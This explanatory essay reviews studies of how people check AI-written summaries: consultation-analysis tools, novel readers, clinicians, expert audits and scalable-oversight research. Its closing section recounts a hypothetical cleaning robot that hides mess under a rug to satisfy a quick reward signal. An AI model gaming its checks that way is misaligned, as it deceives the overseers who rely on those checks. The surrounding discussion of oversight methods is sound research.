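Corrections sometimes changed the main finding. On one question, Consult counted 318 responses for the most common theme and 277 for the second. After the officials' corrections, the counts were 250 and 329. Makinson and colleagues describe the effect on rankings as minimal because no theme on that question moved more than one place, but a summary based on Consult's counts would have named a different theme as the most common.

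A larger test followed in 2025, on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. Two people independently checked each of 17,000 answers, and one person checked each of the rest. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged in 73% of the single-checked answers (F1 0.82). When two reviewers checked the same answer, they chose identical themes 65% of the time (F1 0.71). The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

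The comparison doesn't establish this, because every reviewer saw Consult's themes first. If two reviewers each change the themes on a random 20% of answers, each matches Consult on 80%, but both keep Consult's themes on only 64%. They will therefore usually match each other less often than either matches Consult. Reviewers may also accept a suggested theme they would not have chosen themselves. The two F1 scores also come from different answers, and experts had given feedback on the themes in between.

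There is a similar problem with the results for the water review, where Consult helped sort the responses. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The comparison is uneven because Consult had two chances to match and the groups had one. If Consult had matched each group 60% of the time, independently, it would have matched at least one of them 84% of the time. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison. They were 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and each group, and 0.74 between the two groups.

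Experts spent 22 hours checking those results. At 19 seconds per answer, the median in the benefits consultation, that would be enough time to check about 4,200 answers, far fewer than the 50,000 responses the government says Consult analyzed.

A blind test avoids the influence of the tool's suggestions. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) used one for a similar tool. F1 was 0.75 when people assigned the themes without seeing the tool's choices, and 0.93 when they edited its choices in live consultations. The two tests used different questions, so the influence of the suggestions may account for only part of the gap.

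In the blind test, the tool also identified only about 75% of the themes that people had found, based on matching by a language model. The Department for Transport therefore has people read a random sample of responses to look for missing main themes before the tool counts anything. Its guidance for drawing up a list of themes by hand recommends reading 100 to 200 responses. A sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one mention of a theme that appears in 3% of responses. A sample of 200 has the same chance for a theme that appears in 1.5%, but both the tool and the people could easily miss rarer themes.

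None of the figures for Consult show whether it handles rare but important points well. In the benefits consultation, the check on theme rankings excluded any theme found in fewer than 5% of answers to a question. Reviewers marked 4.5% of the single-checked answers "None of the above", meaning that the answer made a substantive point missing from the list of themes. The Incubator for AI reasonably took this as evidence that the list had no major gaps. But 4.5% is about 3,200 answers, and the theme counts don't show what those people said.

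## Do experts, or people who have already read the sources, solve the problem?

Researchers can also look for raters who already know the sources. These raters can notice omissions because they know what the summary should have included, and researchers don't have to pay them to read the sources. Kim and colleagues tried this with novels, and other groups have tried it with specialists in news and medicine.

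### Readers of new novels

Kim and colleagues recruited 14 native English speakers through the freelance marketplace Upwork who said they had read at least one book published in 2023 or 2024. They took 26 books from the readers' lists and had five language models summarize each one. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. Readers labeled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence from the book where they could. They could see the full text on screen and search it by keyword. They also commented on each summary as a whole, including anything important it left out.

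The books had to be new because language models have probably seen famous novels, and summaries of them, in training. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarize 25 classics both from the full text and from memory. AI judges usually found the full-text version more complete, but for a few books, including *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, they often preferred the version from memory. A good summary of a classic is therefore weak evidence that a model can summarize an unfamiliar book. Models trained since 2024 may also have seen reviews and summaries of the books Kim and colleagues used, so a fair repeat of their study would need new books and new readers.

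Readers earned $200 per book, for a total cost of $5,200. They took about 11 hours to judge each book's five summaries, or about five and a half minutes per claim. Reading a novel of this length takes just under six hours at Brysbaert's average rate, so checking the claims took almost twice as long as reading the book would have. Hiring people who had already read the books therefore saved only about a third of the combined reading and checking time.

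The readers' tastes also determined the sample. Nearly half of the books are at least partly romances, and only one is nonfiction. Someone who needs to check a summary of an obscure archive may not find a rater who has already read the archive.

### What the readers found

Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the 247 unfaithful claims by subject and set aside 42 that needed clarification from the readers.

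| What the claim was about | Share | A claim from a summary | Why the reader rejected it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The state of a character or relationship | 38.6% | Roman's father is pressing him to join the family business | His father bribes people to get him his dream job |
| An event | 31.5% | Patricia confronts June about the manuscript | She never does |
| Cause and effect | 11.2% | Lilly's ex-boyfriend becomes a suspect because the murders were meticulous | He becomes a suspect because he had abused her |
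| The book as a whole | 11.2% | The story is non-linear | It is largely linear |
| A character's thoughts or feelings | 7.5% | Juniper feels admiration when she meets Athena | Nothing in the book shows that she admires her |

Many of these claims are interpretations of what happens in a scene, which helps explain why half of them took indirect reasoning to refute. According to one summary, a character called Dean stirred up tension with a palace server. The reader replied that the scene only showed another character being protective and gave no reason to infer tension. A rater who found the right page might still need to know the characters to judge that claim.

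Readers complained of omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and in 65% to 85% of those by the other models. Depending on the model, a third to two-thirds of summaries lacked key events. These figures are probably too low, because readers wrote free-form comments and did not list everything that was missing. They also noticed that at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries focused too much on the ending and too little on the beginning.

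Some errors came from pages of the book that weren't part of the story. One reader complained that a summary kept discussing the digital age, although the book isn't set in the modern world. The model had apparently picked up the theme from a list of the author's social media accounts at the back of the book.

### Whether the readers were right

Kim and colleagues could measure agreement on only two of the 26 books, because finding several people who had read the same book was difficult and expensive. The second reader gave the same label as the first on 91.3% of 115 claims (kappa 0.62). They disagreed on ten claims, compared with about 26 expected by chance. The check covered labels for claims, so it doesn't show whether two readers would notice the same omissions.

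For five books, Kim and colleagues also compared each reader's labels on the first and last summaries they judged. The summaries shared 46 claims, and the readers labeled all 46 the same way both times. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a claim that two models make independently is more likely to be true, so most of these labels were probably "faithful" both times. A reader who misremembered a scene would also repeat the mistake.

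The instructions said that readers should rarely need to reread, so memory matters here. According to research cited in *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026), people who read longer narratives tend to remember the gist better than the precise details. A reader may reliably know who married whom but miss a wrong date or an error about a minor character's job.

Asking readers for quotations reduces this risk, but when they rejected a claim, their quotations supported every part of their reasoning only 52% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that the quotations often gave too little context for someone who hadn't read the book to judge the claim. GPT-4 Turbo also did worse at detecting unfaithful claims with only the readers' quotations (F1 score of 0.26) than with the whole book (0.39). Anyone who wants to verify a reader's judgment may therefore have to read the book too.

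### Book summaries since 2024

In early 2024, readers marked 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, compared with 78% for both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, 72% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 69% for Mixtral. Only four summaries were entirely faithful. All five models are now obsolete, and later studies have mostly measured other things.

*Attention Flows* compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 older novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Software matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. Hicke and colleagues found that the models emphasized endings more than the human writers did. The matching was imperfect (F1 of 0.80 against human labels on four novels), and the comparison measures coverage, so it is little evidence of whether the summaries are faithful.

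*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) scored faithfulness in book-length summaries and found frequent hallucinations in every model it tested. The best was GPT-4o, which is now out of date. Liu and colleagues found that models from early 2026 still made errors, especially in claims that required reasoning or synthesis beyond the source text. Readers had found similar errors in summaries of novels two years earlier.

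*LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models can detect unfaithful summaries of novels. Half of its test summaries contained hallucinations, many of them planted by software. On texts of about 100,000 tokens, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 83% balanced accuracy, and GPT-5.2 reached 74%. Guessing would score 50%. Newer, stronger models may do better.

None of these studies had readers of new novels check claims by a 2026 model, so they don't update the 91% figure, which is probably higher now.

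Readers can also write test claims instead of judging summaries. For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), readers of 67 novels wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false. *LongNovel* borrowed the idea of pairs for its human checks, in which two people saw a hallucinated summary next to a faithful one. Their agreement on which summaries contained hallucinations was 0.90. The comparison makes errors easier to spot, but someone checking a real summary has no faithful version to compare it with.

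### How an expert panel works

For most subjects, the people who know the sources are specialists. A panel of them needs a shared standard, because two specialists may know the same facts and still apply different rules. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, describe how they built such a panel to judge AI systems' answers to questions about politics and current events:

1. Recruit two groups. Senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders set the standard, and specialists in particular subjects apply it. Each panel includes people with different professional and political outlooks.
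2. Interview the senior experts about how they judge information, and turn their answers into written guidelines.
3. Have the specialists judge trial items, find out where they disagree, and revise the guidelines until agreement stops improving.
4. Have the specialists judge new items independently.
5. Send disagreements to a senior expert, who decides the final label.

The trial rounds in step 3 seem to help. When specialists classified the sources an answer cited, for example as scholarly or journalistic, revising the guidelines raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.74 to 0.82. Specialists who had not helped develop the guidelines then reached 0.83 on new items. But agreement in the trial rounds can be a poor guide to agreement afterward. When the question was whether a state controlled the outlet, alpha was 0.93 in the trial set but 0.69 on the new items.

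Agreement on facts was much lower. Specialists with fact-checking experience looked up about 300 claims and marked each true or false. Alpha was 0.39, compared with 0.72 for judging whether an answer was politically neutral. About a fifth of the claims were unsupported. If the specialists rejected claims at that rate, an alpha of 0.39 means two of them agreed about 80% of the time.

The specialists also wrote down their reasons, which showed that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could find the same statements by the same governments and differ on whether they added up to "most states". In such cases, the final label depends on where one senior expert draws the line. Without the written reasons, these disagreements could easily have looked like oversights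 by half the experts.

Some experts probably missed some errors. Wilde and colleagues had senior fact-checkers review more than 200 claims that an AI judge had rated false and experts had rated true. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One claim was that all restrictions on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. The review covered only disputed claims, so 60% is not the experts' overall error rate. Step 5 also can't catch a mistake that both experts make.

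### Clinicians checking patient records

Doctors often have to rely on summaries of records they have no time to read. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) cites a finding that one in five patients arrives at the hospital with a chart about as long as *Moby-Dick* (206,000 words).

In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians checked 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Each patient had one summary written by a doctor and one by a language model. Three clinicians judged whether each statement was supported, not supported or not addressed by the patient's notes. In one AI-written summary, for example, a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure.

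The work took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgment and more than five hours per patient for each of the three clinicians. A majority vote settled most disagreements. Another 478 statements went to two more physicians, who discussed the statement with a third if they disagreed.

| Statements judged | Agreement, all statements | Agreement when at least one clinician chose "not supported" |
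| --- | --- | --- |
| Single claims from AI-written summaries | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Sentences from AI-written summaries | 84.7% | 31.4% |
| Single claims from doctors' summaries | 73.3% | 33.2% |
| Sentences from doctors' summaries | 66.6% | 32.1% |

The last column understates how often clinicians agreed, because it leaves out every statement they all accepted. Even so, the figures are very low. They appear to be averages over pairs of clinicians, so a two-to-one split would count as 33%. Clinicians rarely all rejected the same statement.

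The clinicians agreed less about the doctors' summaries, partly because those doctors knew things that were not in the available notes. The clinicians then had to decide whether a statement was wrong or just missing from the notes.

Chung and colleagues also built an AI checker and suggest that it outperforms the average clinician. It matched the final human labels on 88.8% of claims and 92.7% of sentences from AI-written summaries, while clinicians matched one another on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. But clinicians match a majority that includes their own vote more often than they match a single colleague. If every disagreement had been a two-to-one split, the average clinician would have matched the majority on about 94% of claims and 92% of sentences. By that measure, the checker did worse than clinicians on claims and about as well on sentences.

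Unlike these labels, the 2025 rating instrument measures omissions. It rates nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. A nine-person panel that included physicians, software developers and data scientists developed it over three rounds of discussion and testing. Seven physicians then trained on example cases and completed 779 evaluations, each of one summary of three to five notes about a patient.

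The study calls the raters' reliability high because the intraclass correlation, which compares real differences between summaries with the noise in ratings, was 0.867. That figure describes the average of five physicians' scores. If the average of *k* raters has a reliability of *R*, a single rater's reliability is

*r* = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1) × *R*)

For five raters and an *R* of 0.867, *r* is 0.57, almost the same as the study's Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575. For accuracy alone, *R* is 0.791, *r* is 0.43 and alpha is 0.394. A hospital that asks one physician to check a summary should expect reliability closer to *r* than to *R*.

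The physicians may not have read everything. Junior physicians typically took 10.9 minutes per evaluation, including reading the notes, and senior physicians took 9.8. The notes had a median length of 2,971 words and the summaries 329. Even at 300 words per minute, the fast end of Brysbaert's normal range, reading both would take 11 minutes, which is longer than either group typically spent on reading and scoring combined. Physicians can skip routine parts of a note that a layperson would have to read, so some skimming is reasonable.

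But the median accuracy score was 5 out of 5, even though half the summaries came from models that the researchers had told to make mistakes. Either the models made few factual errors or the physicians missed some. The physicians' thoroughness scores also varied more for longer notes, although even those were a small fraction of the length of a 206,000-word chart.

### Specialists judging research summaries

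A summary of medical research is harder to check than a summary of one patient's notes, because there may be hundreds of relevant papers. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) asked ten headache specialists to each summarize the evidence on one clinical question in 200 to 300 words. Three AI systems answered the same ten questions using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. Each specialist then judged all four summaries for five of the other questions, without knowing who had written them.

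The 200 assessments took more than 120 hours, an average of over 36 minutes each. Specialists started from 10 points and deducted one for each flaw. For correctness, the experts' summaries averaged 9.14 and those by the best AI system, based on Anthropic's Sonnet, averaged 9.12. For completeness, the averages were 8.86 and 8.40, but the difference was not statistically significant. The specialists nonetheless preferred the expert's summary in 26 of 50 comparisons of four summaries. They correctly identified which summary the expert wrote 64% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In their comments, they valued details the scores didn't capture well, such as drug doses and clinical judgment.

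Thirty-six minutes is enough to check some references but not to read the literature on a question, so specialists who deducted points for a missing concept or key paper had to rely largely on what they already knew. A specialist who hasn't heard of a recent trial won't notice that the summary omits it. A specialist who firmly believes a treatment works may accept a claim that the cited papers don't support.

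Outside knowledge can also lead raters to judge whether a summary is true rather than whether it is faithful to its source. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one summary said that the novel *Wildfire* was the first in its series. The reader rejected this claim because the novel is the second, but noted that the book doesn't say so. The correction was useful, but the reader was no longer judging the summary against its source. About 6% of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analyzed depended on outside information.

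Clinicians in earlier work had agreed poorly, and Lozano and colleagues suspect this was partly due to differences between specialties, so they chose a panel from one specialty. They did not test this explanation with a mixed panel. Specialty may matter less when raters check a statement against a patient's notes. The clinicians in *VeriFact* came from fields as different as pediatrics and anesthesiology, and they still agreed on most claims from AI-written summaries.

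Narrow expertise is a bigger problem for coverage. A summary of a hundred papers on one drug may need a cardiologist to judge the drug's effects on the heart, a pharmacologist to judge the doses and a statistician to judge the trial designs. They could divide the claims among themselves, but each would know only part of the literature, and none could say whether the summary gave each part the right weight.

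## Does it help when an AI system gathers the evidence for the rater?

A specialist checking a report built on a hundred papers is unlikely to know all of them. AI software can search the literature, quote relevant passages and list objections, leaving the decision to the specialist. This helps if specialists are better at weighing evidence than at finding it, but it fails if they accept the software's conclusions uncritically or miss the same errors it does.

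### Specialists auditing AI verdicts

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried this with deep research reports in *DeepFact*. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty. Three AI systems each answered two of the questions, and the student chose the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, so it apparently rests on the work of only five students.

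Each report contained hundreds of claims, so the researchers sampled about 40 per report. They favored claims central to the report's argument and claims that an AI checker had found doubtful. The students checked each claim against the published literature as a whole, not just the cited passages, and marked it as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. A sentence failed if even one detail in it was unsupported.

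Among the 621 claims were 143 hidden test claims. The students knew that there were some and that their full pay depended on passing them, but not which ones they were. The researchers made 120 of these false by altering real sentences from the reports, imitating mistakes they had seen in a pilot study:

- **Wrong source:** They swapped two studies of antibiotic resistance, so that each got credit for the other's finding.
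- **Wrong analysis:** They changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300.
- **Overgeneralization:** A study had found that persistence was one of several factors in language learners' listening scores. They made it the main one.

The other 23 were true. They were narrow, cited statements that a language model and then a person had checked against the cited source.

The audit worked as follows:

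1. The student labels every claim without AI help.
2. An AI system checks the same claims and gives a verdict on each, with its reasons and evidence.
3. Where the verdict differs from the current label, the student compares the two sets of reasons and keeps or changes the label.
4. A different AI system checks the revised labels, and the student again reviews the disagreements.

The researchers told the students that both their own labels and the AI verdicts contained mistakes, but not how good each AI system was.

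| Stage | AI system | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on test claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

DeepFact-Eval is the researchers' own checker, which searches the web, summarizes the documents it finds and then asks detailed follow-up questions about each one.

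The project took more than 400 expert-hours, including in-house work on a separate set of computer science reports. Even if all 400 hours had gone into these 621 claims, the unaided stage would have averaged about 25 minutes per claim. Huang and colleagues found in their pilot that a hard claim could take hours. The 60.8% therefore describes specialists with limited time, and more time might have raised it.

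The audits took less expert time, partly because experts had fewer claims to review and partly because they spent less time on each. In the last two audits, they spent about 30% as long per claim as they had at the start. Reviewing only some of the disagreements would have saved more time. When Huang and colleagues recalculated the results with a random three-quarters of the disagreements reviewed in each round, final accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 85.3% when half were reviewed.

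### What the gain in accuracy means

Since 120 of the 143 test claims were false, someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%, which is higher than the experts scored either unaided or after the first audit. That strategy would have done badly on the claims the researchers had not falsified, because experts eventually judged only 27% of those unsupported. But the test score depends mostly on catching planted errors, so it is a poor measure of whether experts wrongly reject true claims.

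The experts got better at catching planted errors. The test had 120 false claims and 23 true ones. Unaided, the experts judged 87 claims correctly, so they caught between 64 and 87 of the false ones (53% to 73%), depending on how many true claims they accepted. After the third audit they judged 130 correctly, so they caught at least 107 false claims (89%). They may also have become too strict, since they could have scored 130 while rejecting as many as 13 of the 23 true claims. The published accuracy combines true and false claims, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

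Huang and colleagues also compared the AI verdicts with the experts' answers before and after an audit. The shares add up to the accuracy figures for the first audit, and the counts below follow from them.

| Expert's first answer | AI verdict | Expert's answer after the audit | Test claims | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
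| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |

The AI system alone was right on 104 claims (73%), the experts alone on 87, and the experts after the audit on 115. The experts adopted the correct verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where only the AI system had been right, and kept their own in 19 of the 23 cases where only they had been right. If they had accepted every verdict from the AI system, they would have been right on 104 claims instead of 115.

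However, a second look could have produced much the same pattern without any evidence from the AI system. A careful person who rechecks disputed answers will correct many of the wrong ones and keep most of the right ones. In the audits, experts learned which claims to recheck and got both evidence and more time, and there was no control group to separate these effects. The recalculation with fewer reviews doesn't separate them either, because claims that nobody reviewed kept their old labels.

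Practice may also have contributed. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people from the same pool check Gemini-written sentences without AI help in two rounds. Average accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one, when the pool had more experience. Some of them had used AI assistance in between, so the gain doesn't measure practice alone. It is much smaller than the 30-point gain in *DeepFact*, but it shows why a control is necessary.

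A better experiment would randomly divide the disputed claims into three groups. Experts would recheck the first group with no further information, the second knowing only that an AI system disagreed, and the third with the AI system's evidence. They would have the same amount of time per claim in all three groups.

Huang and colleagues asked their experts to label claims again about a month later. The experts gave the same label as before to 92.7% of the ordinary claims, but they could see all the AI verdicts and reasons as they worked. This shows that their decisions were stable, though an AI system could still have persuaded them of something false.

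### Model-written critiques

An older experiment did include separate unaided raters. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to write short criticisms of summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The passages in the experiment were about 1,500 to 2,900 words long and take 6 to 12 minutes to read.

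For each question, the researchers used three summaries: one by a model, one by a person writing honestly and one by the same person with a deliberate, hard-to-notice flaw. Six raters who hadn't seen the passage each received one summary, either with or without help. They listed all the flaws they could find, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. Those with help saw eight criticisms by the model, with duplicates removed, and could copy or edit any of them.

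Raters who had a model's help listed about 50% more flaws. More of them also found the flaws that were planted deliberately, which are the best evidence because the researchers knew what they were. In one summary, soldiers came to take a girl's mother, and the model flagged this as an error because they took her father. The people who wrote the flawed summaries checked whether raters had found the intended flaw and whether the raters' other criticisms were valid.

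| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters who found the deliberate flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed with AI help, so raters did not become much less discriminating. But because there were more criticisms in total, the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Raters edited only 15% of the model criticisms they used.

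The largest increase was in minor criticisms and criticisms of missing content. An assistant that has processed the whole source can point out omissions, and these raters could confirm them by rereading a short passage, which would be much harder with a novel.

Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to better overall judgments. Raters with help gave the model's summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 without help, but nobody knew the correct ratings. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a commentary by a former colleague of the researchers, says they also tested whether critiques made raters' judgments of quality faster or more accurate. The paper left out those results because the effects were small and a clear result would have taken a huge amount of human time. The commentary calls the work promising but not yet convincing as an approach to alignment in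 practice.

### Help with reviewing research papers

Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report larger gains in an experiment on a related task in *FactReview*. They built software that extracts the claims in a research paper and checks them against other publications, the paper's derivations and its code, which it sometimes runs. The software marks each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, and links the verdict to its evidence.

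Ten graduate students with reviewing experience reviewed 36 papers. Three students reviewed each paper: one without help, one with a report from this software, and one with a report from Codex, a general-purpose AI agent.

| Help | Problems found per paper | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 minutes |
| Codex | 7.1 | 33.7 minutes |
| FactReview | 9.4 | 24.8 minutes |

The people who counted the problems didn't know which reviews were written with help. Nobody reviewed the same paper twice, so the difference can't be due to a second reading.

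The comparison may still favor FactReview, because a real problem counted only if it was on a reference list. To make the list, annotators started from claims that FactReview's own software had extracted, then removed invalid ones and added any they noticed were missing.

Reviews with FactReview were also fast, averaging about 25 minutes, including the time spent reading the FactReview report and checking its evidence. At Brysbaert's average rate, reading a typical 5,900-word paper takes that long by itself. Most reviewers therefore probably read only parts of the paper and had little chance of noticing problems that the software had missed.

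The published totals imply that the 60 papers from which these 36 came had an average of at least 23 problems each. FactReview alone found 77% of them, so its reports probably contained more than the 9.4 problems per paper that reviewers listed. Reviewers may have left out minor problems or not had time to check them all.

The software also wrongly marked 6.8% of flawed or questionable claims as supported across 300 papers, compared with 15.3% for Codex. A reviewer in a hurry is unlikely to check a claim marked as supported in the report.

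### Over-reliance on the AI system's conclusion

Assistance can make raters faster but worse at catching errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were false. A third of the participants could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI explanation.

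Irons and colleagues report how often each group accepted answers and how often it judged them correctly. If *p* is the share of answers accepted and *a* is accuracy, then with 30% of answers false,

share of false answers accepted = (*p* − *a* + 0.3) / 0.6

| What participants saw | Average time | Accuracy | True answers accepted | False answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 91% | 26% |
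| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 98% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with AI explanations accepted 60% of the false answers. Overall accuracy does not show this because most of the answers were true. If only 10% had been false and each group had kept the same acceptance rates, the group with AI explanations would have had the highest accuracy, at 92% compared with 89% for the group with the full article, despite missing the same share of errors as before.

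The explanations misled people so often partly because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong. But participants thought a different AI system was checking whether the answer was correct. A tool designed to look for problems might do less harm. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people gave most weight to the underlying evidence, whether or not they also saw an explanation. Participants considered explanations useful for spotting where the AI system might be unreliable.

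The three kinds of help led to similar accuracy for simple facts such as a location, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than people with AI explanations. Most claims in a summary of a large source collection are closer to lists and summaries than to simple facts.

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI system's output cause over-reliance. They focused on 280 sentences where their AI fact-checker was least confident and was right only 60.5% of the time. Raters averaged 69.3% accuracy without help and 73.3% with only the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found.

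| Sentences on which the AI verdict was | Raters without help | Raters with search results and quotations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

The small difference in the second row could be due to chance, but the evidence did no detectable harm. When raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to between 84% and 86% on sentences it had judged correctly. They did significantly worse than raters without help on sentences it had misjudged, so their overall accuracy did not improve. Showing arguments for both verdicts, a simple form of debate between AI systems, did not improve accuracy either.

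In the later round, evidence alone no longer helped the more practiced raters, and the full output, including the fact-checker's confidence, made them significantly less accurate. A team that tests an assistant on new raters may therefore need to test it again once those raters have experience.

The experts in *DeepFact* saw the AI system's reasons and verdicts, the combination that misled Jain and colleagues' raters, but they changed only 4 of 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their expertise may have helped. They had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI verdict, unlike the participants in the study by Irons and colleagues. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found that answering first can reduce over-reliance.

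### Errors that rater and assistant both miss

When an expert and an AI system make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to review. In the first *DeepFact* audit, the expert and the AI system agreed on 80 test claims. They were wrong on 16 of these, and the experts corrected none of the 16. This one-in-five error rate would probably be lower in an ordinary report, where fewer claims are false.

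If the experts' errors and the AI system's errors had been unrelated, we would expect about 15 shared errors (143 × 0.39 × 0.27). The actual number was almost the same, so the AI system gave the experts a nearly independent check. If it had failed only on claims that the experts also got wrong, they would have shared 39 errors, and the audit could have corrected at most 17 of the experts' 56 mistakes.

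The assistant and the specialist may be more likely to miss real errors than planted ones, because whatever misled the AI system that wrote the summary may mislead them too. Suppose the only trial that found a drug caused liver damage appeared in a journal that the usual search engines don't cover. The system that wrote the summary would miss the trial, the assistant that checked the summary might miss it too, and the specialist might never have heard of it. The assistant would find plenty of papers that report no harm, the specialist would agree, and the claim that the drug doesn't harm the liver would pass. The risk is greater when the same model writes and checks the summary, as in part of the experiment by Saunders and colleagues.

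An assistant can also detect a problem without telling the rater what it is. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at recognizing flawed summaries than at writing criticisms that explained the flaws. The gap did not shrink in larger models. A rater who sees only the written criticisms would get no help with flaws that the model detected but did not explain.

Shared errors can then become part of the standard for judging later systems. The experts in *DeepFact* revised their labels after reading arguments from DeepFact-Eval, and Huang and colleagues later scored DeepFact-Eval against the revised labels. With GPT-4.1, it matched 83.4% of them, but some of that agreement may come from errors the experts accepted because of its arguments. Huang and colleagues recognize the risk that labels will drift toward the AI systems' tendencies, and they plan a new expert audit whenever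 revisions affect more than 5% of the labels.

A different or stronger assistant can expose some shared errors. At least 3 of the 16 shared errors had been corrected by the end of the third audit, because only 13 test claims were still wrong. Hidden test claims also help, because researchers know the answers even when the expert and the AI system agree. But they cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. In *DeepFact* they tested individual statements, so they could not detect what a report left out.

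Researchers can also recheck a random sample of the claims that the expert and the assistant agree on. In the first *DeepFact* audit, about 260 claims needed no further expert work. If researchers had thoroughly rechecked 60 of them and found no errors, up to 11 of the 260 could still have been wrong. A different specialist would need to do the recheck with different search tools, or it could repeat the original mistakes.

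## Why was book summarization an early test of overseeing AI?

Expert audits and model-written critiques belong to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems on tasks that are too expensive for people to judge directly. OpenAI ran an early experiment of this kind in 2021, using book summaries. Its researchers trained a language model on judgments from raters who had not read the books, then paid people to read 40 other books and score the model's summaries of them. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) calls this the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques, methods for making AI systems do what people intend.

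### Where the idea came from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, its developers would reward it according to how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that after every training attempt, so the developers have to use a quicker signal, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that signal might learn to hide the mess under a rug. The paper suggests combining a few thorough inspections with many quick ones, much as researchers now use a sample of human ratings to correct an AI judge's scores.

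That works only if somebody can do the thorough inspection. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks too large for any one person to judge, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a huge computer network. In its method, iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for harder questions.

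One of Christiano and colleagues' tests was equivalent to tracking a card through repeated, identical shuffles of a 64-card deck. To find where a card is after ten shuffles, you can find where it is after five, and then where a card in that position will be after five more. They hoped the same approach would work for documents too long for a person to read, because the person could split up a question about a hundred-page design while looking at only small parts of it. But they tested the approach on just five toy problems, and a program did the splitting, so the results don't show whether people can split up real tasks.

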